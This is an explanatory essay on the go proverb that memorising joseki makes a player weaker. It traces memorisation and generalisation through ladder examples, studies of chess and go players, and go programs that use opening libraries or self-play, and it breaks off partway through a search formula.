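# Memorised openings and generalisation in game-playing systems: the go proverb that learning joseki loses two stones

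## Joseki, the proverb and what it means to generalise

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, compete to surround territory on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A joseki is a standard sequence of corner moves that players consider fair to both sides when the surrounding position suits it. Students of go have memorised joseki for centuries, but they have also long repeated a proverb that learning joseki makes you two stones weaker. The complaint is that a player who knows a sequence by rote plays it where it does not fit.

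One could make the same complaint about game-playing programs. They learn stock openings and other common patterns from human games or from games against themselves. Many play extremely well, but that does not show whether they would still do so if the surroundings, starting position or opponent changed.

### The game and its corners

Players take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection, and stones don't move once placed. A stone's liberties are the empty intersections next to it along the lines, and touching stones of the same colour form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari. A group that encloses two separate empty intersections can never be captured, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

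Both players start in the corners because the edges of the board form part of the boundary around their territory. Surrounding a square of nine points takes six stones in a corner, nine along a side and twelve in the middle. Since games start this way, the same corner sequences come up often.

In *Go Seigen's Josekis*, a study of the twentieth-century master's openings, Fairbairn translates joseki as "fixed stones" and tries to dissuade amateurs from thinking the word means equality. Professionals regularly played some joseki while disagreeing about which side came out ahead. In everyday Japanese, the word can refer to a routine such as walking the dog every evening, and Fairbairn prefers to define a joseki as a sequence "worth learning for regular use". There is a lot to learn. For the avalanche, a famously complicated joseki, he counts over 2,000 games in a single database and well over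 600 different lines.

Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones. A player who is two stones weaker has a roughly even game when starting with two black stones on the board and White moving first. The value of those stones in points follows from komi, the compensation White receives for moving second in an even game, commonly about 7 points. If having the move is worth 7 points, an extra move is worth about 14, since passing turns a lead of 7 into a deficit of 7. Two extra stones are therefore worth about 28 points, and subtracting the 7 that White gains by moving first leaves Black about 21 points ahead, a large lead given that strong players often win by only a few points.

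### The proverb and its two stones

Nobody seems to know who coined the proverb. The go site Gobase lists it as "When you study joseki, you lose two stones in strength" and credits it to "anonymous". On the go server Pandanet, a professional, Ms Kobayashi, quotes it to a reader without the number, as "Learning josekis, I got weaker", and adds only that it has been around a long time. In *Learning Joseki*, a go forum thread, Boyce mentions having heard that "you lose two stones when you learn joseki", and another player replies that the verb was probably "memorize".

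The version with "learn" is a claim about all study of joseki, which hardly any strong player would accept, while the version with "memorize" is about only one way of studying. The figure of two stones is folklore. None of these versions comes with records of someone's games from before and after learning joseki, and 21 points is a suspiciously large loss for a habit that affects the first part of the game.

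### Two ways to go wrong

Stones elsewhere on the board can make a joseki's standard result bad, but joseki books deliberately leave those stones out. Smith (1908), an early English guide to the Japanese game, explains in the chapter *“Joseki” and Openings* that the Japanese masters analysed each corner as if nothing in the neighbouring corners could affect it. Smith adds that in real games players skip from one corner to another, and a few stones in one corner change the situation in the neighbouring one.

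The British Go Association's *Learning something useful from a joseki* gives a good example of this. White approaches a black corner stone, and Black replies with a pincer, a move that attacks the approaching stone from its other side. Black probably does this because White is already strong further down the board, so a peaceful extension by both players would suit White too well. The joseki diagram doesn't show those white stones, so someone who memorises it learns the pincer without the reason for it.

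A change of opinion about the whole board can even turn a bad joseki into a good one while the corner stays the same. Fairbairn describes a quiet corner move that a seventeenth-century writer condemned as too low. Kitani Minoru made it popular shortly before the Second World War, for reasons to do with how a corner fits into the whole opening, and it is now about four times as common as the move it displaced. The strategy blog resigning in sente (2021) advises choosing a locally second-best joseki that faces the right way over a locally best one that faces the wrong way. Gobase's verdict on one long variation of the avalanche depends strongly on two other corners. Takemiya Masaki, a professional the site consulted, had given up the avalanche altogether and recommended a simple variation to beginners.

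The other problem is that the opponent may leave the sequence. A joseki consists of good moves by both sides, so a player who departs from it often makes a mistake, but the mistake does no harm until the other player punishes it. Smith gives a handicap joseki in which White plays C15 at the third move. He notes that this is not White's best move and "will win if Black does not know how to reply". In his analysis, Black comes out ahead after another 25 moves. In the British Go Association's example, Black can depart from the main line with a natural-looking defence that seems to leave White surrounded. But White has a forcing sequence that threatens to capture a cutting stone, gets out into the centre and makes a safe shape at the side. A player who had memorised only the main line would have no particular reason to look for it.

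A learner notices when the opponent leaves the memorised sequence, but can easily miss that the sequence doesn't suit the surrounding position, because every move still matches the book. Kobayashi says the frightening thing about joseki is that if you use them wrongly, "you play bad moves without realizing it".

### One corner on two boards

Ladders show the problem most clearly, because a single distant stone can decide them. In a ladder, the attacker puts a stone in atari, the defender extends to gain a second liberty, and the attacker takes one of the two away. This repeats in a diagonal zigzag across the board. The attacker has to choose the correct side each time or the stone gets out, as Pandanet's *Tesujis and techniques* shows. The whole string dies if the chase reaches the edge, but if the string first meets a friendly stone, called a ladder breaker, it gains liberties and escapes.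 The attacker is then in real trouble, with weak stones along the path, and the defender can put two of them in atari with one move, according to All About Go's *Useful Tips*.

*Using joseki in real games* (Duan, 2019), a lesson by a Chinese professional, analyses a joseki that depends on a ladder. Coordinates give the column as a letter, A to T without I, and the row as a number counted from the bottom. The joseki begins in the upper right: Black R16, White P16, Black M16, White Q13, Black P15, White O15, Black P14, White Q16, Black R14, White O14, Black P13, White R17, Black R15. White is to play. In the diagram, X is a black stone and O is a white one.

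```
   A B C D E F G H J K L M N O P Q R S T
19 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
18 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . b . . .
17 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . O a .
16 . . . . . . . . . . . X . . O O X . .
15 . . . . . . . . . . . . . O X . X . .
14 . . . . . . . . . . . . . O X . X . .
13 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . X O . . .
12 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
11 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
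10 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 9 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 8 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 7 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 6 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 5 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 4 . . . c . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 3 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 2 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 1 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
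```

White can play a (S17), which is greedy, or b (Q18), which is safe. Point c is D4, in the opposite corner.

If White plays S17 on the board as it stands, with the lower left empty, Black cuts at O16. Play continues White N16, Black O17, White N17, Black P18, White P17, Black O18, White N18, Black Q18, White Q17, which leaves Black's five stones in the corner one liberty short in the race to capture. So far White is doing well. But Black cuts again on the outside with N15, White has to jump to L18 to rescue the three stones on the N line, and Black plays N14. The white stones at O15 and O14, which separate Black's five from the black stones outside, now have a single liberty at O13. White runs to O13, Black plays O12, White N13, Black M13, White N12, and so on down the long diagonal through the centre until White runs out of room. White has "completely collapsed", in Duan's words. The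 right move was Q18, which secures the corner and defends against the cut.

If a white stone is added at D4 and nothing else changes, the chase goes as before for 35 moves, until White's string reaches E5. Black can block one side of the E5 stone, but White then connects to D4 on the other side, and the ladder fails. S17 is now the right move and Q18 is a mistake, though a much smaller one than S17 was without the stone at D4. If Black plays quietly instead of cutting, Duan puts the greedy S17 more than 10 points of territory ahead of the safe Q18, though White uses one extra move. D4 is fourteen columns and thirteen rows away from S17, and the corner is identical on both boards, so White can't tell which move to play by studying the corner alone.

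Checking for a stone on the diagonal isn't enough either. Duan shows the same joseki in a game between Wang Yao and Lee Sedol, where it arose in the lower right and the ladder ran towards a white stone at D16. Because that stone broke the ladder, White chose the greedy move. Duan explains that many professionals would still cut as Black, because Black can later play D15, which makes the ladder work again and also threatens White's upper-left corner. White has to deal with the ladder, and Black breaks through at C15. The threat is severe only because the players had already exchanged Black F17 for White C14 nearby. According to the lesson's translator, Daniel Hu, the go program Leela Zero rated the outcome as even. So the value of a move in the lower right depended on an exchange in the upper left that had no obvious connection with it.

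Penalties in other ladder joseki range from a few points to one side collapsing, according to players in the forum thread *Joseki Ladder Breaker's value* (2013). In an amateur game from the Australian Go Association's *Advanced Ladder tactics* (2023), Black "has learned a joseki and is determined to play it", but the sequence is sound only if a ladder works. White's obvious ladder, starting at Q7, runs into a black stone at C16 on the far side of the board. White could settle for a wall instead, or could extend at R8 first, which shifts the ladder onto a path where it succeeds. White has to calculate on the actual board to find R8.

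Sometimes two finished joseki interfere with each other. *Ladder study* (2020), another forum thread, starts from a board where White has just caught a black stone at M17 in a ladder that points at a familiar joseki in the lower left. Black has moves in the lower left that break the ladder, but they damage Black's own position there. The recommended plan is for Black to make one of these damaging exchanges early and then extend the chased stone a little, so that White has more to lose when Black plays the ladder breaker. Both joseki are ordinary, but studying each one alone would not teach this plan.

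### The dispute over the proverb

Kobayashi doesn't believe the proverb. When a reader, Mr Maeda, asked whether he could get stronger without studying joseki, she told him that learning them is bound to help anyone who tries to understand the meaning of each move. She hadn't studied them herself as a child. This caused her no trouble in ordinary go clubs, but at tournaments she felt uneasy, not knowing whether she was playing joseki or her own inventions. She allows that not studying them is also an option, since a player who thinks hard enough may play a joseki without knowing it.

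Toshiro Kageyama, a professional whom Math for Love's *Josekis* (2011) quotes at length, is harsher about rote study but equally in favour of joseki. His first rule for studying them is not to assume that learning the moves is enough. "Josekis are not to be learned, but created", he writes, though he also counts their study among the first steps to getting stronger. When he jokingly equates joseki scholarship with weakness, he is describing people who study joseki badly. Cho Chikun, another leading professional, goes further. In a passage that a player posted in Boyce's thread, he sees no value at all in being able to recite 200 or 300 sequences.

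Some players defend rote learning. In the same thread, a player posting as Joaz Banbeck argued that someone who keeps losing the corners starts every middle game behind, and so learns the wrong habits for the rest of the board too. Banbeck thought even blind memorisation would give that player normal positions to learn from. Another player, Kirby, thought memorising does harm only when it becomes an excuse not to think during the game. In 1908, Smith had told beginners to follow the examples in his chapter as closely as possible in actual play.

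All of them could agree that a joseki helps a player who understands it. They disagree about players who know the moves but not the reasons for them. Banbeck's argument looks strong for beginners, whose improvised corners are probably worse than a misapplied joseki. It looks weaker for players who can already read out a fight but have stopped doing so. Nobody in the exchange counted games to test the argument.

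Kageyama imagines a student objecting, "The move is the same whether you know what it means or not." When the joseki fits the rest of the board, the student is right about the move, so it is hard to tell from watching someone play well whether they understand the joseki or have only memorised it.

### The same distinction in machines

Memorisation, for a person or a program, means producing a good move because that position, or one very like it, came up in training. Generalisation means producing good moves in positions where recalling the training examples is not enough. The definition of memorisation has to include similar positions. Kobayashi remarks that the same position never appears twice in go, so if any new arrangement of stones counted as a test of generalisation, every program that reached the middle game would pass. A useful test has to change something that affects which move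 is good.

Many modern game programs contain a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns a position into a suggested move. Training adjusts those numbers, in some systems to match the moves in recorded games and in others to win more often. In self-play, the program trains on games it plays against itself instead of on records of human games. It therefore does not depend on human joseki, but it still trains only on positions that its own style of play leads to.

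A system's training distribution is the range of positions it learned from and how often each kind occurred. An out-of-distribution position is one of a kind that was absent or extremely rare in training. Duan's joseki shows why frequency matters. If a white stone stood on D4 in nine out of ten training games, a program that looked only at the upper-right corner and always answered S17 would pick the right move in 90% of new games of the same sort, which would look like skill. In games without the stone on D4, the same program would be wrong every time.

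A program that searches looks ahead through possible moves and replies before it chooses, so it could in principle follow the ladder down to D4 even if it had never seen this joseki. A ladder is long, but at most steps each side has only one sensible move. Programs have varied a good deal in how well they handle ladders in practice. Search in go programs is usually measured in visits per move, roughly the number of times the program runs forward from the current position to examine a continuation. The same network can play far better with thousands of visits than with none, so researchers who report a result about generalisation need to state how much search the program had.

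Strength is usually reported as an Elo rating, which is computed from game results. The Elo model predicts that a player rated d points above an opponent will score an average of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 about 0.91. Only rating differences within one pool of opponents are meaningful, so an Elo rating from an online chess server cannot be compared with one from a set of go programs.

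A player can also have a high rating despite making many mistakes, as long as the opponents in the pool fail to exploit them. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna (2024) gives the example of the board game awari, for which Romein and Bal had built a database of perfect play. According to the database, the two top programs chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases, although experts had assumed they were almost perfect.

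### What a test can change

The cleanest test is to keep the familiar pattern and change something outside it, as with the stone on D4. A player who ignores the rest of the board must give the same answer both times, so one of the answers must be wrong. Such pairs are hard to find because the tester has to be sure that the distant stone changes the correct answer.

A tester can also have the opponent reply with a legal move that is rare in the training games, as in Smith's C15. If the move is bad, it weakens the opponent's position, so a player who understands the game should do better than usual. Doing worse against bad moves than against good ones is a strong sign of rote play.

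Starting the game from an unfamiliar position prevents a system from using any of its memorised openings. The tester can scatter a few stones on the board in go, or shuffle the pieces on the back row in chess. Familiar shapes may return as the game goes on, so the first moves are better evidence of how well the system generalises than the final result.

Finally, the rules can change. Komi is the example closest to joseki. Go Seigen spent most of his career switching between games with komi and games without it, and Fairbairn traces much of the modern development of joseki to that. Without komi, Black can accept a solid, slightly slow result that would lose with it, even though the stones on the board are the same. Results from changed rules are the hardest to interpret, because even a player who understood the old game perfectly would have some relearning to do. A drop in performance therefore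 doesn't prove rote play unless the tester knows how large a drop to expect from someone who understands.

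## How human players fare outside their memorised openings

The proverb is true only if studying openings lowers a player's results overall. Testing this directly would mean teaching joseki by rote to one group of players, leaving a similar group alone, and comparing both groups' results before and after. None of the studies below did that. The chess studies mostly compare how well players do in familiar and unfamiliar positions. That doesn't test the proverb, because a player who does worse in unfamiliar positions may still be no worse in them than before they prepared, and much better in familiar ones.

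Much of the evidence comes from chess, where players also memorise openings and have had Elo ratings for decades. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) looked at how soon players, ranging from average to master level, left known opening sequences in 76,562 games from 2008. They estimate that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves, although the figure depends on an assumption about how many alternatives masters choose between at each turn. Stronger players knew more moves, but that doesn't prove that memorising helped them, because strong players have usually done more of every kind of study.

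### Specialists in one opening

Many chess players stick to a few openings, so two players with the same rating can know different ones. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009) used this to compare specialists in two openings. They gave the players positions from both openings and neutral positions that were hard to trace to any opening. The players had to recall some positions from memory and find the best move in others. Each group's familiar positions were the other group's unfamiliar ones, so the researchers could separate the effect of specialisation from any difference in difficulty between the two sets.

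The participants were strong players, from candidate masters to grandmasters. All but one did best on positions from their own opening, according to a summary in Gobet, Johnston and colleagues (2014), *No level up!*, a paper on whether video game skills transfer to other tasks. Outside their own opening, they performed one standard deviation lower on average, so a specialist playing within it did about as well as a player one standard deviation stronger.

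One standard deviation is about 200 Elo points, but this is only a rough guide to the size of the effect because the participants were solving problems, not playing games.

The players also considered fewer moves in their own opening than in other positions, and followed them further, probably because a specialist already knows which few moves deserve attention. Bilalić and colleagues concluded that how an expert tackles a problem depends more on familiarity with that type of problem than on general strategies. They doubted that anyone would find general strategies worth teaching to future experts.

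The players kept most of their skill, though. A master who drops by 200 points is still much stronger than an average club player. The size of the drop is also weak evidence for or against the proverb, because the study compared specialists with other specialists. Testing whether specialising had made them worse at other openings would have required similar players who had never specialised. Specialising probably does weaken a player's other openings to some extent, if only because it leaves less time to study them.

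### What masters see on the board

Older research suggests why strong players depend on familiar positions. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a chess position to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds, then asked each to rebuild it on an empty board. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

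Chase and Simon proposed that masters remember groups of pieces, which they called chunks. If short-term memory holds only about five items, a master who can recall 20 or more pieces must be storing them in chunks of four or five, much smaller than a whole position. In a further test with nine positions from master games, the master recognised four of the games but recalled those positions hardly better than the others (83% against 79%), so having seen a position before made almost no difference as long as its parts were familiar.

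In their memory task, Chase and Simon tested one player at each level on only two random middle-game positions, so they could easily have missed a small advantage for stronger players. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments that showed players random positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them, and the exception was Chase and Simon's. If skill made no difference, the probability of the strongest group doing better in at least 12 of the 13 would be 0.0017. The advantage is small, as an extra 400 Elo points went with recalling about one more piece on random boards, compared with about five more on real ones.

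Gobet and Simon's main explanation is that a few familiar chunks turn up by accident even on a random board, and masters spot more of them because they know more chunks. They found the same pattern in a computer model that had learned its chunks from real games. Experts in other fields have a similar advantage. In *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) combined 28 samples from games, music, programming and other areas, and found a correlation of 0.41 between expertise and recall of scrambled material. The correlation fell to 0.29 when they corrected for weak results that researchers had probably left unpublished.

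Remembering a board is a different skill from playing well on it, and a random board is much stranger than an unfamiliar opening. Still, chunks would explain why the opening specialists lost some, but not most, of their strength. In a position from someone else's opening, a specialist would still recognise the many small patterns that occur in every kind of game, and would miss only the ones peculiar to that opening.

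### Professionals who learned from go programs

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best go players in the world. Professionals soon began to copy the openings of AlphaGo and its successors, which were much stronger than they were, and within a few years the practice had spread through the whole profession. If professionals had only memorised these moves, their play should have improved only up to the point in each game where the copied sequence ended.

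Professional go players certainly copied programs' opening moves. *PGD* (2022), an analysis of a large database of professional games, reports that after 2016 the share of moves matching a program's choice rose very significantly in the first 50 moves of the game, and much less after move 50.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, measured the quality of the moves as well. They took 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals had played between January 2014 and March 2020, and had the program Leela Zero choose its own move in each position. The score for a human move was

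gap = (win probability after the program's move) − (win probability after the human's move),

with Leela Zero estimating both probabilities. A gap of zero means that the human move was as good as the program's, and the average gap was about 3.5 percentage points.

The gap hardly changed in the first year and a half after AlphaGo's victory. It fell markedly after October 2017, when Leela Zero became available for anyone to download. Nearly all of this improvement was in moves 1 to 50. For moves 51 to 140, the gap was about the same after Leela Zero as before AlphaGo. Professionals whose military service kept them from studying with the programs did not improve, which makes it more likely that the programs were responsible.

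The three researchers think players learned little from AlphaGo because they could see only its moves, whereas Leela Zero also shows its predicted continuations and its estimate of who is winning. That is plausible, but Leela Zero also made memorising easier, so the timing fits both explanations. A professional in 2016 had a limited number of AlphaGo games to copy. With Leela Zero at home, the same player could look up the best move in any position and memorise as many as they liked.

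A larger study set out to separate them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. Their judge was KataGo, another go program far stronger than any human. Move quality was comparatively flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Several results count against pure memorisation:

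- About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved as well.
- By move 21, 99% of games had left every sequence in the database, yet the improvement continued through moves 21 to 50.
- Players also improved at replying to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice.

They also looked at the first move in each game that made its sequence different from all earlier games. Before the AI programs, these new moves were on average 0.61 percentage points of win probability worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the move number. Afterwards, the gap was only 0.09 points. Players had become better at leaving known sequences and were leaving them earlier. Some of the new moves could have come from private study with a program, so the researchers added 600,000 moves from AI games to the older records and counted again. The trend towards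 earlier departures hardly changed.

None of these tests rules out memorised joseki. Once White plays a new move in the upper left, every later position in that game counts as new, even if both players then play a memorised joseki in the lower right. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, or the first choice of whichever program the player studied with. Professionals can also memorise a program's best answers to an opponent's deviations. Memory seems unlikely to account for all the improvement up to move 50, since players still have to choose joseki that work together, but these results can't show how much it contributes.

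So the gain extends past the sequences that players could have copied exactly. It is more doubtful that it extends past the opening. The 2023 study stops at move 60, and Shin and colleagues saw no improvement between moves 51 and 140 in 2020. The Korean games lasted 216 moves on average, so the observed gain covers less than a quarter of a game. But the later moves didn't get worse either, as they should have if copied openings had been leading professionals into positions they couldn't handle.

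There is some evidence that the programs changed the middle of the game in another way. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another, which they call strategic tension. They treat each connected group of stones, and each area whose ownership is still unclear, as a node in a network. They then add a stone at a random empty point and see how far KataGo's prediction of who will own each node shifts. After several such trials, the link between nodes i and j gets the weight

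w(i,j) = e^(−d/L) × |average of Δi·Δj| × √(Ei·Ej) / 19,

where d is the distance between the nodes, L is a length that shrinks as the board fills up, and Δ is the shift in predicted ownership. E depends on a group's liberties or an area's size. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, a single number that is high when many parts of the board are strongly linked.

In professional games, tension was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed above its old level. Professionals' games after 2016 had higher tension than their predecessors' games well into the middle game, so the change in style extends beyond the opening.

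Higher tension does not mean better play, however, since beginners' games have more of it than professionals' games. Beginners start fights everywhere and leave them unsettled. The rise in tension also began eight years before AlphaGo, when go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so imitation of programs can't easily explain why it began.

Cerioli and colleagues also counted errors (moves that lost more than 3 points by KataGo's estimate) in games where both sides still had a reasonable chance of winning. Professionals after 2016 made almost none in the first 40 moves. Their error rate rose to between 5% and 10% in moves 80 to 150, and to nearly 15% around moves 170 to 190. Well-prepared openings would produce this pattern, but so would openings being easier to play accurately. Without the same figures for professionals before 2016, it's impossible to tell whether today's players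 handle the complicated positions better or just reach them more often.

### Shuffling the back row

Top chess players often play the first 15 to 20 moves of a game from analysis they prepared at home. In 1996 the former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed a more drastic remedy for memorised openings, a variant called Chess960 or Fischer Random, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. A Dutch enthusiast, van Zuylen van Nijevelt, had suggested random starting positions in 1792, according to *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025). The international chess federation added Chess960 to its laws in 2008 and began to sanction world championships in 2019.

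The shuffle must put each side's bishops on squares of opposite colours, and the king between the two rooks so that castling, a joint move of king and rook, remains possible. Black's pieces mirror White's. There are 4 × 4 ways to place the bishops, then 6 squares for the queen and 10 ways to place the knights. The rooks and king fill the last three squares in the only order allowed, which gives 4 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 960 positions, including the ordinary starting position. Nobody can prepare all 960 to a depth of 15 or 20 moves, so players have to start thinking almost at once.

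Chess960 would be a poor test of understanding if the new positions were much harder or more lopsided than the usual one. Barthelemy evaluated all of them with Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human. White's average advantage was 0.33 pawns, and the ordinary position, at 0.28, was quite typical. Barthelemy also estimated how hard it is to find the best move during the first ten moves by each side. At each turn, the difficulty in bits is

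S = log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/10)),

where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best moves in hundredths of a pawn. An obvious best move adds almost nothing, and two equally good moves add one bit. The totals run from 2.6 to 17.2 bits, with the ordinary position near the average. This is a debatable way to measure difficulty, because choosing the wrong one of two equally good moves costs nothing. But neither measure makes the ordinary position look special, so a player who plays worse in Chess960 over many different starts can't easily blame the positions.

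Game results, unlike engine evaluations, could show how well ordinary ratings predict people's results in Chess960. Players rated 200 points above their opponents should score about 0.76 per game. If they averaged only 0.70 in Chess960, that would correspond to a gap of about 147 points and would suggest that roughly a quarter of their advantage came from knowing openings better. If they still averaged 0.76, openings could still matter, because both sides lose their preparation in Chess960. The result would mean only that both had relied on it about equally.

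### When the familiar move is wrong

The proverb implies that preparation can make a player worse, which is a stronger claim than that players struggle without it. Experiments show that this can happen. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of experts* (2008), gave chess players problems that had a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one, and lowered their problem-solving to about the level of players three standard deviations (roughly 600 Elo points) weaker. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. It closely resembles what happens when a go player starts a well-known joseki and never looks for the move that suits the rest of the board.

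The effect was weaker in the stronger players. If every added pattern made a player more rigid, the effect should have been greater in them, since they know more patterns. The experimenters had also chosen problems in which the familiar answer was inferior, whereas in real games answers usually become familiar because they tend to work.

Whether memorising a joseki helps a player therefore depends on how often it fails to suit the board. Suppose it gains 2 points over what the player would have improvised when it suits the board, and loses 10 points when it doesn't. The player then benefits on average if it fails to suit the board less than one time in six. A beginner who improvises badly gains more from each success and can tolerate more failures. A strong player who could have worked out a good move anyway gains less, so the proverb's warning applies more to that player. Even then, the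 player would have to make about two 10-point mistakes in every game, and gain nothing from the joseki that did fit, to lose the 21 points that two stones are worth.

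## Joseki in go programs, from stored libraries to self-play

None of the studies of human players compared people who had learned joseki by rote with similar people who hadn't. That experiment is easy with a go program, because a programmer can add a library of joseki, change nothing else and count the wins. Programs of the 1990s and 2000s often had such a library. Programs that learn by self-play have none, but they still play joseki, so their training may have left them with something like a memorised library.

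### Libraries of corner moves

Go programs improved greatly when programmers began to store common patterns of stones, each with a suggested move. Bouzy and Cazenave (2001) count this among the field's breakthroughs in their survey *Computer Go*. The best programs of the time combined patterns with many quick tactical searches, but were still far weaker than the best human players.

Stored moves were valuable because go programs could search so little. The Many Faces of Go won the United States computer championship three times between 1988 and 1992. Its programmer, Fotland (1993), reports in *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go* that it examined fewer than 100 positions before each move. A chess program on a personal computer could examine 100,000, because a chess position is much quicker to evaluate.

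Fotland stored joseki as a branching diagram of moves that starts from an empty corner. The program follows the branch that matches the moves played so far in the corner, and the branches that continue from there are its candidate moves. Branches rejoin where different move orders lead to the same position. By 1993 the library held over 36,000 moves, mostly copied from joseki books. At Fotland's rate of about 400 moves an hour, entering them all would have taken around 90 hours. A later tournament entry by Fotland lists 44,000 joseki moves and a separate library of the first 25 moves from 6,000 professional games.

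The library also contained moves labelled as bad. The program never played them, but it needed replies in case the opponent did. Other labels marked complex moves and tricks, which the program avoided unless it was behind. The stored replies only helped against mistakes that somebody had entered. Li and Koh (2005) tried to cover more mistakes by looking for the stored sequence most similar to the position on the board, instead of requiring an exact match.

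GNU Go, a free program, recognises joseki by position and not by the order of moves. For each stone in a stored pattern, it counts the stones in the rectangle between that stone and the corner of the board. A pattern matches only if every stone has the right colour and every count is right. An extra stone inside the pattern prevents a match, while a stone further away makes no difference. When the opponent plays a move that isn't in the library, no joseki pattern matches, and GNU Go chooses its reply with general patterns and tactical reading, as it would anywhere else on the board.

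### Making the library look at the whole board

A corner pattern produces the same move whatever stones are in the opposite corner, so on its own it would fail on Duan's two boards, where a white stone at D4 decides whether White should play S17 or Q18. GNU Go's programmers dealt with this by attaching conditions to individual patterns. The manual's example comes from the taisha, a complicated joseki in which connecting on the outside is bad unless a ladder works. GNU Go plays four moves on an internal copy of the board and accepts the pattern only if it reads that it can capture a particular enemy stone. This reading takes in the rest of the board, so a ladder breaker on the far side changes the result.

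This works well, but someone has to know that the joseki depends on a ladder and write the condition for it.

GNU Go must also decide whether to play in the corner at all. It gives every candidate move a value in points, and the library sets a minimum for joseki moves: 40 for urgent ones, 27 for standard ones and 15 for minor ones that a player can safely postpone. A move elsewhere can still have a higher value. When there are several joseki moves, the program is supposed to choose among them by its normal valuation, and where that goes wrong, the manual recommends adjusting the values by hand.

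The Many Faces of Go used a more general method. It played each stored variation out on the board and evaluated the final position, so it could choose a joseki that worked well with the neighbouring corners. But a good choice depended on an accurate evaluation, and the program's American rank was 13 kyu, roughly 13 handicap stones below the lowest amateur dan grade.

Fotland also tried to collect new patterns automatically. The program replayed professional games, and whenever the professional chose a move it hadn't considered, it saved the surrounding stones as a pattern. This was much less useful than he had expected. Many of the moves belonged to fights too large for an eight-by-eight pattern, or depended on deep reading rather than the shape of the nearby stones. The program was therefore copying good moves without the reasons for them, like a student who memorises joseki without understanding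 them.

### A program with and without joseki

Baier and Winands's *Active Opening Book Application for Monte-Carlo Tree Search in 19×19 Go* reports the experiment that is missing for human players. It quotes a longer version of the proverb, in which learning joseki loses two stones but "studying joseki gains four stones strength". They used the program Orego, which chose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, playing many fast, partly random games forward from the current position and favouring the moves that won most often. This method was poor at openings because the effects of an early move show up only much later.

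One library was built from the winners' moves in about 50,000 games by strong players. One part stored whole-board positions from the first 50 moves, and the other stored single corners of ten by ten points with the next move played there. If each corner could hold any of 100 finished joseki, there would be 100 million combinations of four corners, so a game soon reaches a position that a whole-board library doesn't contain. A corner library finds matches far more often, but it has no information about which joseki suits the other corners.

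Orego then played 5,632 games in each setting against GNU Go, with 10 seconds per move. In the rote setting, it played the library's most common move without any search, as long as the library had a match. In another setting it searched as usual, but each library move started with 40 imaginary wins, so the search tried those moves first but could still reject them.

| Orego's use of the library | Win rate against GNU Go | 95% confidence interval |
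|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 38.0–40.5% |
| Rote: play the most common stored move | 40.2% | 38.9–41.5% |
| Search restricted to stored moves | 41.7% | 40.4–43.0% |
| Search with a head start for stored moves | 44.2% | 42.9–45.5% |

Playing joseki by rote had no measurable effect on Orego's strength, while the head start was worth about 35 Elo points. Baier and Winands think that in rote play Orego gained from correct local moves but lost about as much because it chose the joseki in each corner independently.

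A loss of two stones would have lowered the win rate a great deal, so this result is evidence against the proverb's figure, at least for this program. But Orego had little opening skill to lose, because without the library its only guidance was to play on the third or fourth line or near another stone. It resembles a beginner who plays corners worse by improvising than by misapplying a joseki. A program that improvised better might have played worse with the same library.

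The opponent mattered too. GNU Go has its own joseki library, so it probably followed standard lines more often than most programs. When Orego with the head start played against Orego without a library, it won only 50.6% of the games, which is indistinguishable from half. The opponent's odd opening moves probably took it out of the library almost at once. Baier and Winands add that the library could even do harm in such games, if the program starts a joseki and then can't find the moves that make it work. They saw no obvious way to learn from strong players' games how to punish bad moves, since those moves don't occur there.

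### How a self-play program chooses a corner move

AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions in games between strong human players, then improved by self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used no human games. It has a single network that receives the whole board and produces a probability for every legal move and an estimate of who will win (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). KataGo, a free program released in 2019, uses a similar design, which Wu (2019) describes in detail in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*.

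Suppose it is White's turn in an unfinished corner. The network first assigns a probability to each move on the board, including moves in other corners. The search then visits one continuation after another. At each position along the way, it follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c)),

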